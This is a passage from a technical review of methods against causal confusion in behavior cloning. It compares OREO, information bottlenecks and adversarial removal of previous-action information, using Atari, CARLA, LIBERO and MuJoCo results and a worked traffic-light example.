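| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% | 76.4% | 25 of 27 |

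OREO raised the mean by 32 points over plain cloning but the median by only 7. Almost half of the gain in the mean comes from Boxing, where the standard human reference score is just 4.3 points and random play scores 0.1. Plain cloning scored 18.8 there and OREO 36.4, or 445% and 864% after normalization. The fourth column shows the means without Boxing. OREO still comes first, 17.5 points ahead of plain cloning and about 11 ahead of DropBlock, while RandomShift falls below plain cloning.

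The gain is consistent across games, though the headline figure exaggerates it. OREO beat DropBlock in 21 games, tied in one and lost in five. Compared with plain behavioral cloning, it raised the score from 241 to 523 in the racing game Enduro and from 3.2 to 14.2 in Pong. It also beat DropBottleneck, a method that penalizes retaining information, in three of the four games where the same paper compared them.

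OREO did worse than plain cloning in Asterix and Breakout. The Asterix result is weak evidence, because plain cloning scored 292 with a standard deviation of 168 across the eight runs, and OREO's 181 is within one standard deviation of that. Both scores are close to random play. In Breakout, a game of hitting a ball with a paddle, plain cloning scored 5.7 and OREO 4.2, and every other method that drops or alters part of the image also scored below plain cloning. Hiding the ball, which the player has to track, may not explain the drop, since OREO beat plain cloning in Pong, which also has a small ball.

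These policies received one frame at a time, so they had no information about which way anything was moving. Park and colleagues repeated the test on eight games with four consecutive frames, hiding each dropped code in all four at once. The mean score was 62.3% for plain cloning, 68.8% for DropBlock, 71.0% for dropout and 87.4% for OREO. Plain cloning had averaged 70.8% on the same games with a single frame, so the extra frames lowered its score.

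OREO still outperformed dropout and DropBlock with 10 to 50 demonstrations, but not with 5. Park and colleagues suspect that the VQ-VAE trains unreliably on so few. GAIL and DRIL, which learn by acting in the game, both scored below OREO in most of the six games tested, even after 20 million steps of play.

### What the encoder contributes

Unlike plain cloning, OREO hides objects and starts its encoder from VQ-VAE weights. To check whether the VQ-VAE alone explains the gain, Park and colleagues trained policies on the output of its frozen encoder in the same eight games.

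| Policy | Mean human-normalized score |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 70.8% |
| Frozen VQ-VAE encoder | 41.3% |
| Frozen encoder with dropout | 45.7% |
| Frozen encoder with DropBlock | 53.0% |
| OREO | 100.1% |

The frozen encoder made the policy much worse, lowering the RoadRunner score from 18,382 to 5,783. Park and colleagues conclude that features trained only to redraw the screen lack the fine detail needed to choose actions, the same problem they had with β-VAE factors. Pong was an exception. A frozen encoder with DropBlock scored 13.6 there, close to OREO's 14.2.

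This rules out the VQ-VAE's features as the source of the gain, but it doesn't show how much the starting weights help. The ablation doesn't include a policy that starts from the VQ-VAE weights and keeps training its encoder without masking, so it can't separate the effect of those weights from that of masking. It also doesn't test OREO's masks on the frozen encoder.

### Driving in CARLA

Park and colleagues also trained a policy for the CARLA driving simulator on 150 demonstrations in daytime weather. The policy receives the camera image and a navigation command such as "turn left". Each task had 25 routes, and the figures are average success rates over four training runs.

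| Task | Plain cloning | Dropout | DropBlock | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75.0% | 82.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| One turn | 43.0% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Navigation | 16.9% | 30.4% | 21.7% | 35.7% |
| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0% | 26.0% | 19.0% | 30.0% |

OREO performed best on all four driving tasks, but its lead over ordinary dropout is uncertain on the two navigation tasks, where the gaps were only 4 and 5 points and the standard deviations ranged from 4.5 to 10.7. Dropout beat DropBlock on all four tasks, the reverse of the single-frame Atari results, so the argument that image features need larger blocks does not hold everywhere. The driving results show better generalization, but not whether reducing causal confusion contributed to it, because nobody added a nuisance to these recordings or measured reliance on one.

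### Masking the scoreboard in Pong

One experiment in the paper, the scoreboard test in ordinary Pong, does intervene on a nuisance. The table gives the scores that Park and colleagues report for plain cloning. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Trained on | Tested with scoreboard | Tested without scoreboard |
|---|---|---|
| Screens with the scoreboard | 3.1 | −15.6 |
| Screens without the scoreboard | 15.9 | 16.6 |

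The first policy lost almost 19 points without the scoreboard, although the ball and paddles were still there. The unfamiliar blank area could explain some of this loss but probably not all of it, because the second policy had never seen a scoreboard and lost less than one point when one appeared.

Park and colleagues ran this test only on plain cloning. For OREO, they show attention maps instead. In Enduro, the encoder trained by plain cloning was most active around the player's own car and the scoreboard, while OREO's was also active on approaching cars. This is consistent with OREO's policy relying on more objects, but strong activation at a location does not prove that the action depends on it. A direct test would change the scoreboard or the printed number and measure how much OREO's action changes. The policy trained without a scoreboard scored 15.9 on ordinary screens, higher than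 OREO's score on any version of Pong, so removing the nuisance works better when the designer knows what it is.

It is also uncertain whether the printed number was what held plain cloning back in most of the 27 games. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) trained policies on recordings of 20 Atari games, with and without the previous action on the screen, and found this kind of confusion in only a few. Those policies learned from rewards as well as actions, so the result may not carry over to cloning. But OREO also led on the unaltered games, which suggests that much of its benefit is unrelated to the number.

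### A second test, on human play

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, retested OREO while developing a method based on human gaze. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games, trained each method eight times and tuned its settings. With the previous action printed on the screen, OREO's mean gain over plain cloning was 11.3% and its median gain was 7.0%, with gains measured as a percentage of plain cloning's score in the same game.

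OREO beat plain cloning in 11 of the 15 games and lost in Alien, Assault, Breakout and Seaquest. About half of the mean gain comes from DemonAttack, where the score rose from 263 to 492. Without that game, the mean gain is about 6%.

These percentages are not comparable with Park and colleagues' human-normalized scores, but both papers give raw scores and have 14 games in common. On those games, the mean gain over plain cloning was 22% in Park and colleagues' experiments and 10.5% in the later ones, and the median gain fell from 12% to 6.5%. The largest changes were in Enduro, where the gain fell from 117% to 6%, and in Seaquest, where a 66% gain became a 4% loss. Breakout scores were lower than with plain cloning in both papers.

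The two experiments differ in too many ways to say what caused the drop. The later study used human demonstrators instead of a trained network, and it also tuned the number of frames each policy saw. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had a competing method to promote, but OREO did better when they combined it with gaze, so they had some reason to run it well. They left OREO out of their driving experiments because it trained too slowly.

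## Penalizing the information a robot policy keeps about its input

OREO hides objects at random, whether or not they help predict the expert's action. An information bottleneck is more selective because it adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with how much the policy's internal representation reveals about the input, so a detail is worth keeping only if it improves the prediction enough to offset the penalty. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on ten robot policies, aiming to remove redundant detail rather than to address causal confusion. The penalty could also remove a nuisance, but that depends on how well the nuisance predicts the action compared with the cause.

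### Mutual information and the objective

The entropy $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the action $A$, in bits. The mutual information between the action and a representation $Z$ is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once $Z$ is known:

$$I(Z;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid Z)$$

If a driver brakes in half of all frames, the entropy of the braking action, $H(A)$, is 1 bit. A representation that determines the action carries 1 bit about it, and one unrelated to the action carries 0 bits. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) restates the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a variable cannot add information. If the representation $Z$ omits the traffic light, no later layer that receives only $Z$ can recover it.

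In the policies that Bai and colleagues studied, separate encoders turn the camera images, the robot's own state and any written instruction into features, which together form the input $X$. A fusion network turns $X$ into $Z$, and a small output network turns $Z$ into an action. The bottleneck objective, which training minimizes, is

$$\beta I(X;Z) - I(Z;A)$$

The first term penalizes information in $Z$ about the input, and the second rewards information about the action. The weight β sets the size of the penalty relative to the reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty for ten bits about the input equals the reward for one bit about the action. In practice, Bai and colleagues replace the second term with the squared error between the policy's action and the expert's, so setting β to 0 gives plain cloning. Wen and colleagues had earlier combined a bottleneck with an adversary to address the copycat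 problem, but Bai and colleagues use the bottleneck without an adversary.

### Estimating the penalty with a second network

Computing $I(X;Z)$ exactly would require the probability distribution of long vectors, which nobody has. Bai and colleagues estimate it with a second network $T$, a technique called mutual information neural estimation (MINE):

1. Pair each frame's $X$ with its own $Z$.
2. Shuffle the $Z$s within the batch, so that each $X$ gets one from another frame.
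3. Train $T$ to give high numbers to the true pairs and low numbers to the shuffled ones.
4. Use the difference as the estimate of $I(X;Z)$, and train the policy to reduce it along with its error.

The estimate is

$$\hat{I} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\left[T(x,z)\right] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(x,z)}\right]$$

With enough data, this estimate never exceeds the true mutual information, whatever $T$ is. A high estimate therefore shows that $Z$ keeps a lot of information about $X$, but a low one may only mean that $T$ is a poor choice. For example, if $T$ gives every pair the same number $c$, the estimate is $c - \log e^c = 0$, even if $Z$ is a perfect copy of $X$.

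This matters because training the policy lowers the estimate. The policy can do that by discarding information, or by encoding the same information in a form that $T$ can't use well. For example, dividing every number in $Z$ by 1,000 removes no information, since the next layer can multiply it back, but a $T$ trained on the old scale would barely distinguish one frame's $Z$ from another's. In the simulations, $T$ was a small network with a learning rate between a tenth and a hundredth of the policy's, so it could easily have adapted too slowly to track such changes.

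As Bai and colleagues write it, the fusion network adds no noise. Deng and Jia (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that $I(X;Z)$ then equals the entropy of $Z$. If every recorded frame gives a different $Z$, however small the differences, $Z$ still identifies the frame exactly and the true information has not fallen.

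On one group of tasks, the estimate dropped to a quarter of its original value while the success rate rose by 7.7 points. The lower estimate does not establish that $Z$ lost information. To test that, one could freeze the trained policy and train a new, larger estimator on it, or train a network to predict one particular feature from $Z$.

A variational bottleneck avoids much of this problem. Like a β-VAE, it adds noise to $Z$ and penalizes the distance between the distribution of $Z$ and a fixed Gaussian. *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025) describes this penalty as an upper bound on the mutual information, so lowering the penalty limits the mutual information too.

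### Results in simulation and on real arms

Bai and colleagues used two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and CortexBench. In LIBERO, a single policy controls a robot arm that follows written instructions, across four suites of ten tasks. CortexBench has 14 tasks, ranging from moving objects with a robot hand to making a simple figure walk, and each task has its own policy. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

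| Benchmark | Policy | Plain cloning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | BC-MLP | 16.8% | 25.7% |
| LIBERO | BC-RNN | 15.4% | 20.5% |
| LIBERO | BC-Transformer | 48.4% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO | BC-VILT | 48.2% | 53.8% |
| CortexBench | ResNet | 73.4% | 78.1% |
| CortexBench | ViT | 33.3% | 35.4% |
| CortexBench | R3M | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| CortexBench | Voltron | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| CortexBench | VC-1 | 57.0% | 59.3% |
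| CortexBench | MPI | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The penalty raised all ten averages, but the results for single tasks on CortexBench were less uniform. Across the six policies, it raised the score in 56 of 84 comparisons, lowered it in 19 and left it unchanged in 9. Much of the ResNet gain came from one task with a walking figure, where the score rose from 64 to 87.

The LIBERO figures are more trustworthy because they come from the last epoch of training. On CortexBench, Bai and colleagues followed earlier practice by testing each policy every 5 or 10 epochs and keeping the version with the highest success rate, which inflates the scores. If a policy always has a 70% chance of success and is tested ten times, with 25 trials each time, the best of the ten results will average around 84%. Plain cloning had the same advantage, so the practice need not favor the penalty, but differences of two or three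 points deserve little weight. The method also did not rely on recordings alone, because choosing a version by its success in the environment uses the same kind of evidence that de Haan and colleagues used to choose a mask.

The penalty helped BC-VILT only when β was within a certain range, and Bai and colleagues found that values around 0.0001 gave stable improvements. They used different values for different policies and sometimes for different tasks. For ResNet, the values for the two robot-hand tasks differed by a factor of fifty. If they chose β by success rate, the comparison would favor the penalized policy, because it had several attempts at each score while plain cloning had one.

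On LIBERO's spatial suite, where the robot must pick out a bowl by its location, BC-VILT gained only 3.5 points, compared with 7.7 on the suite that varies the goal and 9.0 on the suite that varies the object. Bai and colleagues suggest that compression damages information about layout, but the results for their other policies don't support this very well. BC-MLP gained 11.7 points on the spatial suite, and BC-RNN and BC-Transformer gained slightly more on the spatial suite than on the object suite.

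Much besides the penalty affects these scores, as results in the appendix illustrate. On the object suite, plain BC-VILT succeeded in 56.2% of trials when trained on 10 demonstrations per task, but in only 43.0% when trained on 45. Adding the penalty with 45 demonstrations raised success to 52.0%, still below the 10-demonstration result without it. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to the quality of the data.

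They also tested the penalty on a real robot arm, with one policy trained for single tasks and a larger one, CogAct, that follows instructions. The CogAct tests added distracting objects, random positions and objects that weren't in the demonstrations, so these tests came closer to a distribution shift than the simulations did. The penalty improved most of the results, but each task had only 10 trials. With that few, two policies that both succeed half the time will often differ by two or three successes by chance.

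None of these experiments deliberately included a nuisance feature or measured how much the policy relied on one. Bai and colleagues describe robustness to changes in the environment or task as underexplored.

### Bounds that assume no distribution shift

The paper supports the penalty with theorems as well as experiments. Two of them, adapted from earlier work, limit the generalization error:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{X,A}\left[\ell(\pi(X),A)\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell(\pi(x_t),a_t)$$

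The first part is the expected loss $\ell$ on new frames, and the second is the average loss on the $n$ recorded frames. The bound on their difference tightens as $I(X;Z)$ falls or $n$ grows. Both theorems assume that the recorded and new frames come from the same distribution.

In imitation learning, that assumption holds for new recordings of the expert but not for the policy's own runs. The policy that copies the previous action at the traffic light does equally well on old and new recordings, so its $\Delta$ is close to zero, as the theorems lead us to expect. Yet when it drives, it never leaves the junction. A tighter bound would make its good score on held-out recordings more certain but would not change how it drives.

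The second theorem uses $I(X;Z \mid A)$, the information $Z$ keeps about the input beyond what the action reveals. *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025) derives a similar bound. The simplest version of that bound assumes that the encoder does not depend on the training data, which the paper acknowledges is too strong an assumption.

Conditioning the penalty on the action makes it less effective against causal confusion. A nuisance that always matches the expert's action carries no information beyond the action, so keeping it adds nothing to $I(X;Z \mid A)$. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) recommends the conditional version, observing that reducing $I(X;Z)$ alone cannot separate relevant content from cues that merely accompany the label in training. The conditional penalty may help remove cues that predict the label loosely, but it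 does little to remove a cue that predicts the label almost perfectly.

### A nuisance against an imperfectly read cause

A small example shows what the penalty selects. Suppose a driver brakes in half of all frames, and only when the traffic light is red. The policy's encoder reads the light correctly in 95% of frames, while the previous action matches the current one in 99%. A two-valued feature that disagrees with such an action in a fraction $q$ of frames, equally often either way, carries

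$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits about it. The nuisance therefore carries 0.92 bits and the cause 0.71. Storing either one takes 1 bit. If their errors are independent, storing both takes 1.32 bits, because they usually agree, and gives 0.96 bits about the action. The last two columns show the objective for a weak and a stronger penalty, and the lowest value wins.

| What $Z$ keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the action | Objective at β = 0.05 | Objective at β = 0.3 |
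|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The cause | 1 | 0.71 | −0.66 | −0.41 |
| The nuisance | 1 | 0.92 | −0.87 | −0.62 |
| Both | 1.32 | 0.96 | −0.89 | −0.56 |

Among these four options, keeping both features is best when the penalty is weak. Once β exceeds about 0.12, keeping only the nuisance is best, and above 0.92 it is best to keep nothing. Keeping only the cause is never best, because it incurs the same penalty as keeping only the nuisance and is less predictive.

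A tight bottleneck makes this copycat policy worse because it discards the cause and keeps the nuisance. Suppose the light has turned green and the car is still braking. A policy that uses both features gives braking a probability of 84%, while one that uses only the nuisance gives it 99%. If actions are drawn from these probabilities, the car moves off after six or seven frames on average under the first policy and after about a hundred under the second. If the policy always takes the likelier action, the car stays put in both cases.

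If the encoder instead reads the light perfectly, the cause carries the full 1 bit about the action. Keeping the nuisance as well adds 0.08 bits of information about the input but none about the action, so any β between 0 and 1 favors the cause alone. Without the penalty, a representation that keeps both would fit the recordings equally well, so the bottleneck works as intended here.

For camera-based policies, the unfavorable case is probably the more common one. A distant traffic light covers only a few pixels, while the policy often receives the speed or the last command as an exact number. Human experts also vary their actions for reasons no camera records, which limits how well even a perfectly perceived cause can predict those actions.

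### Theory on when compression helps

The two outcomes match a general result from *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) studied when a linear model that minimizes error and entropy will still work in a new environment, after training on several environments in which the link between the nuisance and the label varies. The bottleneck can succeed where ordinary training fails if the cause contains all the information about the label that the input offers, and the cause's values in the new environment also appeared in training. If the cause contains only part of that information, the bottleneck alone fails. In a test of the first case with three environments, the bottleneck cut the error from 42% to zero. In one test of the second case, the error was 48% without the bottleneck and 49% with it.

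They also give an example in which compression favors a nuisance variable over the true causes. The label depends on whether two coin tosses differ, with some noise, and the nuisance copies the label with less noise. The bottleneck favors the nuisance because it takes 1 bit to store instead of 2 for the tosses, and it predicts the label more accurately.

Their solution adds a second constraint, which requires the same prediction rule to be best in every training environment. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) builds a similar constraint into a deep network and warns that without it, a nuisance may enter the representation because it lowers the training error. If the previous action matched the driver's in 99% of frames from one city and 80% from another, the constraint would discourage the policy from relying on it. But this requires demonstrations labeled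 by setting, from settings where the shortcut's reliability differs, so recordings from a single route would not be enough.

An information bottleneck can discard the cause even when the cause fully predicts the label. Deng and Jia construct a case in which the cause and the nuisance both predict the label perfectly during training, but the cause takes six values and the nuisance two. The cause has an entropy of 2.6 bits and the nuisance 1 bit, so the bottleneck keeps the nuisance. When the nuisance reverses in the test environment, the model is wrong every time. This result depends on their encoder being linear. A nonlinear encoder could reduce the six values to the two groups that decide the label, and the penalty would then be the same for both features. Still, the example resembles a real difficulty in driving, where a pedestrian can appear in countless positions but a brake light is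 either on or off.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) considers another kind of compression, which penalizes the length of the learned rule's description rather than the information in $Z$. That penalty is fixed for a given rule, while the penalty for the rule's mistakes grows with every training example. A model can therefore learn a simple shortcut from a small dataset but switch to the true rule on a larger one, once the true rule's better predictions outweigh its complexity. A small dataset can also keep the model from relying on cues that are hard to learn but predict even better than the cause. In tests on images of colored digits, neural networks switched between features much as the theory predicted.

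This explains why more data can either remove a shortcut or create one. In the traffic-light example with a 95% reading, though, the nuisance is both simpler and more predictive than the cause alone, so no amount of data makes the cause the better choice.

### DropBottleneck on confounded Atari

Park and colleagues object to removing irrelevant information because the nuisance is itself relevant to the action, an objection that applies to any bottleneck. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, they tested this objection with DropBottleneck, which learns to drop the features that contribute least to predicting a chosen target. One version predicted the expert's action, and the other predicted the next screen, as the method's inventors had done to filter out visual noise.

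| Game | Plain cloning | DropBottleneck, action | DropBottleneck, next screen | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 954 | 995 | 896 | 1,056 |
| CrazyClimber | 45,373 | 60,997 | 60,112 | 55,523 |
| KungFuMaster | 15,075 | 15,140 | 15,014 | 18,066 |
| Pong | 3.2 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 14.2 |

OREO scored higher in three of the four games. In Pong, DropBottleneck with the action as its target improved on plain cloning, but ordinary dropout scored higher, at 10.2. So trying to measure relevance brought no advantage over dropping units at random.

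CrazyClimber is the exception. Both versions of DropBottleneck clearly beat plain cloning there, though its lead over OREO is uncertain because scores varied by nearly 8,000 points between runs. The two versions beat cloning by almost the same margin, even though one predicts the action and the other predicts the next screen. The most likely explanation is that both removed information that is useless for either prediction, which would help a policy without reducing causal confusion.

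Park and colleagues' comparison is small, with four runs of each version of DropBottleneck and eight of each other method. They used the better of two penalty strengths for DropBottleneck and did not check whether any of these policies still relied on the printed number. The scores are consistent with their objection, but the objection rests mainly on their argument.

### Bottlenecks in large robot policies

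In 2026, several groups added bottlenecks to much larger policies, for different purposes. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which build on networks trained on images and text from the internet. *StableVLA* (2026) puts a filter between the image encoder and the language model to suppress disturbances such as sensor noise. Bottlenecks suit this case best because such noise does not predict the action.

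*IronMan* (2026) addresses a problem closer to causal confusion. It places a variational bottleneck between a model that predicts video and the policy that acts on its features, and argues that a policy with too many visual cues may exploit incidental correlations that fail when the scene changes. But the objective has the same structure as before, so the policy would still keep an incidental correlation that helps it fit the training data enough to outweigh the information penalty.

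*Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation* (2026) penalizes an internal feature of a policy that produces actions by gradually removing noise. In some versions of this policy, skip connections carry other features around the bottleneck. The penalty doesn't cover those features, so irrelevant information could pass through them unpenalized.

For policies that follow instructions, a bottleneck can also remove something useful. *APT* (2026) explains why such policies often ignore what they are told. If the scene in each demonstration nearly determines the instruction, the instruction adds at most a small amount ε to what the image says about the action:

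$$0 \le H(A \mid \text{image}) - H(A \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}) \le \varepsilon$$

The best policy that uses only the image then has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses both the image and the instruction. A penalty on retained information can only weaken the incentive to keep the instruction.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of damage in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*. They built a small policy that summarizes each camera's 256 image patches in 48 vectors, using the instruction to guide the selection. They trained it with and without this summary, and with and without a variational penalty. The table shows success rates on LIBERO.

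| Image input | Penalty | All four suites | Goal suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 patches | No | 83.2% | 55.8% |
| All 256 patches | Yes | 77.8% | 33.6% |
| 48 vectors | No | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| 48 vectors | Yes | 75.9% | 33.0% |

The goal suite shows the same objects in every task, so the policy can identify the task only from the instruction. Chen and colleagues kept the image fixed, swapped the instruction, and measured how much the visual representation changed. It changed by 49.7% with the 48 vectors alone and by 13.6% with the penalty added. With the penalty, the policy had largely stopped selecting the visual details that each instruction required.

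This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, since all four of Bai and colleagues' LIBERO policies improved on the goal suite. The policies differ in many ways, and Chen and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so the cause is unclear. One possible explanation is the difference between the two kinds of bound. A variational penalty restricts the representation, whereas the MINE-based penalty may restrict it much less than its estimate suggests and help for some other reason, perhaps as a mild regularizer.

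The 48-vector summary offers no particular protection against a nuisance, despite its good results. Each vector has 768 numbers, so the summary holds 36,864 numbers per camera, and a nuisance such as the brake light can be encoded in one bit. LIBERO's test scenes also follow the same distribution as its demonstrations, so a policy that relied on a nuisance could still score well there.

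## Removing one named nuisance from the representation

An information bottleneck penalizes every bit equally, so a nuisance that predicts the action well can remain in the representation when the cause is dropped. Designers who know what the nuisance is can penalize that one feature instead. Wen and colleagues did this for the copycat problem in the 2020 paper that introduced the traffic-light example. They trained the policy's encoder against a second network, the adversary, which was trained to predict the expert's previous action from the policy's internal representation.

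### How two frames reveal the previous action

Policies often receive several recent frames, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. Those frames also reveal what the expert just did. If a car moves half a meter between two frames taken a tenth of a second apart, it is traveling at 5 meters per second. If the two frames are identical, the car is stopped and the driver's foot is probably on the brake.

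Wen and colleagues created the same situation in six robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They hid velocities and external forces from the policy and gave it two consecutive frames of mostly joint positions. The difference between the frames gives the joint speeds. Calculating the last motor command exactly would require a third frame, because a force changes speed, and measuring a change in speed takes three frames. But an expert with a regular gait tends to give similar commands at similar positions and speeds, so a network can estimate the command well from two.

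The policy needs the older frame to infer speeds, so removing that frame isn't a solution. In HalfCheetah, a running task, plain cloning earned a reward of −38 with one frame and 820 with two.

To check for copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, the squared error was 0.00107 for the clone and 0.00860 for the expert. Some cloned policies failed in ways that looked like copying, such as a HalfCheetah that never started to move.

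One reviewer of the paper by Wen and colleagues offered another explanation for the predictability figures. Cloning averages out noise in the expert's actions, which would make a policy more predictable even if it never copied anything. The figures are therefore weaker evidence of copying than they first appear. The reviewer suggested comparing the policy with one that sees only a single frame and so cannot copy.

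### Why the adversary needs to know the current action

In the traffic-light recording, the previous and current actions agree in 99 of 100 frames. Removing everything the representation reveals about the previous action would therefore also remove almost everything it reveals about the current one.

Wen and colleagues solve this with what they call a target-conditioned adversary, which also receives the current action. The adversary then already has any information that the current action shares with the previous one, so removing that information from the representation doesn't help the encoder. The encoder only has to remove any other information about the previous action.

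The difference is easy to calculate for the traffic-light recording if we assume the policy reads the light perfectly. The table shows how many bits of information about the previous action each representation gives the adversary.

| What the representation holds | Adversary without the current action | Adversary with the current action |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic light | 0.90 | 0 |
| The previous action | 0.96 | 0.07 |

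Without the current action, the adversary penalizes the cause almost as heavily as the nuisance. With it, relying on the light incurs no penalty.

The penalty on the nuisance is also small, because the current and previous actions differ in only one frame, so it has little effect unless its weight is large enough. If the policy misreads the light in three frames, as in the original example, the light leaves 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the current action, while the previous action leaves 0.07. The adversary's weight must then exceed about 1.5 for a representation with only the light to do better than one with only the previous action.

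The full method adds a variational bottleneck. The encoder $E$ turns the frames into a noisy representation $e_t$ with mean $\mu_t$, the decoder $F$ turns that into an action, and the adversary $D$ guesses the previous action:

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t)\right] + \lambda\, D_{KL}\left(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(D(\mu_t,a_t),a_{t-1})\right]$$

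Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error. The first term is the ordinary cloning loss, the second is the bottleneck penalty, and the third is the negative of the adversary's error. Training alternates between updating the adversary, which raises the total by predicting more accurately, and updating the encoder, which lowers it by making those predictions worse. Wen and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and α to 2 in every task. In practice, they trained the encoder against the adversary first and added the bottleneck afterwards.

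### Rewards on six robot-control tasks

The table gives the average reward per episode over five training runs. All the policies received two frames, while the expert received the full state. "Unconditioned" means the adversary did not receive the current action.

| Task | Plain cloning | Dropout on the past frame | Bottleneck alone | Adversary alone | Unconditioned adversary and bottleneck | Full method | Expert |
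|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 830 | 2,030 | 1,970 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 223 | 473 | 683 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 577 | 638 | 696 | 607 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −80 | −70 | −57 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 283 | 962 | 929 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 406 | 1,260 | 1,260 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The full method beat plain cloning in every task, even though its error on held-out recordings was higher than plain cloning's in every task. The gain therefore did not come from fitting the expert's data better.

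The contribution of each part is clearest in Hopper. The bottleneck alone raised the reward from 293 to 473, the adversary alone to 683, and the two together to 1,086. The other tasks give less clear support for Wen and colleagues' conclusion that the conditioned adversary is the most important component. The bottleneck alone did slightly better than the adversary alone in Ant and Walker2d and equally well in HalfCheetah, where it matched the full method. Giving the adversary the current action made a large difference in Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah but no real difference in Reacher or Walker2d.

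Dropout on the past frame did worse than plain cloning in five tasks and about the same in Humanoid. Wen and colleagues point out that its inventors designed the method for a nuisance confined to one input. Here the nuisance is in the difference between two frames. Hiding the older frame removes information about joint speeds as well as the previous action, and whenever that frame is visible, the policy can still copy the previous action.

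### What a fresh network could still recover

An adversary may fail because it is badly trained, even when the representation still contains the information. To check for this, Wen and colleagues took a Hopper policy trained with the adversary alone and trained a new network to predict the previous action from the policy's representation and the current action.

| What the new network received | Squared error, in thousandths |
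|---|---|
| Plain cloning's representation and the current action | 0.38 |
| The treated policy's representation and the current action | 5.97 |
| The current action only | 5.00 |

A small network could predict the previous action almost exactly from plain cloning's representation. It did no better with the treated policy's representation than with the current action alone, so it detected no excess information about the previous action. This is more direct evidence of removal than a higher reward. However, the test covers only one task, one small network and frames recorded by the expert. Wen and colleagues don't report it for the full method or for frames from the policy's own runs.

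Removing the nuisance also removed useful information. The policy's error in predicting the expert's next action rose from 0.00089 to 0.00948. With an unconditioned adversary, it rose to 0.01462, so the conditioning preserved some of the useful information but far from all of it.

### Earlier actions, other nuisances and the gap to the expert

A policy that sees a longer history could copy the action from two frames back. In the traffic-light recording, it would be right in 98% of frames, but the car would still never move off. The adversary offers partial protection because it can use the older action to help predict the previous one. By the same calculation as before, a representation that holds the older action gives the adversary 0.05 bits of information about the previous action, compared with 0.07 if it holds the previous action itself. This is an advantage over withholding an input,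 since Lee's drone policy could switch from its last command to its measured velocity without penalty.

The adversary protects only against features that help reveal the previous action, so it has no effect on an unrelated nuisance such as the white background in the bookshelf task. Wen and colleagues did not measure the policy's reliance on other features before and after adding the adversary, so their experiments can't show whether some reliance shifted to those features.

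The full method closed 83% of the gap between plain cloning and the expert in HalfCheetah, 53% in Hopper and only 2% in Humanoid. Results for DAgger, which can query the expert, help to explain the remaining gap. In Walker2d, DAgger reached 2,170 after 1,000 queries, compared with 1,296 for the full method, so two frames of joint positions are enough to do much better in that task. DAgger reached only 1,120 in Hopper, and only 812 in Humanoid even after 500,000 queries, so the difficulty in those two tasks probably comes mostly from something else, such as the hidden forces.

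### Repeating the test on other recordings

Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023) tested the adversary again in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, using a public set of expert recordings. The tests covered four of the same robots, with two or four frames of history, and a simulated lane-following task. The adversary clearly helped in Walker2d, where the score rose from 53.0 to 63.1 with two frames and from 63.2 to 81.9 with four (100 is the expert's level). In the other settings, it gave small gains or made the policy worse. In Hopper with four frames, the score fell from 47.7 to 36.9.

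Seo and colleagues argue that an adversary that predicts the previous action poorly underestimates how much information about that action leaks into the representation, so the encoder can meet the adversarial objective without removing any of it. They also tried a penalty based on MINE, the estimator that Bai and colleagues later used for their bottleneck, and found the same weakness. When they tracked the leak in Hopper with a different measure, they found that the adversary had not reduced it.

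They propose using that other measure as the penalty. It compares pairs of frames to check whether, among frames with similar current actions, those with similar representations also had similar previous actions. With suitable settings, its true value is zero only if the representation adds no information about the previous action once the current action is known. A direct formula estimates it from a batch of frames, so it doesn't require training a second network. This penalty improved on plain cloning in all nine experimental settings, by 0.2 to 26.8 points.

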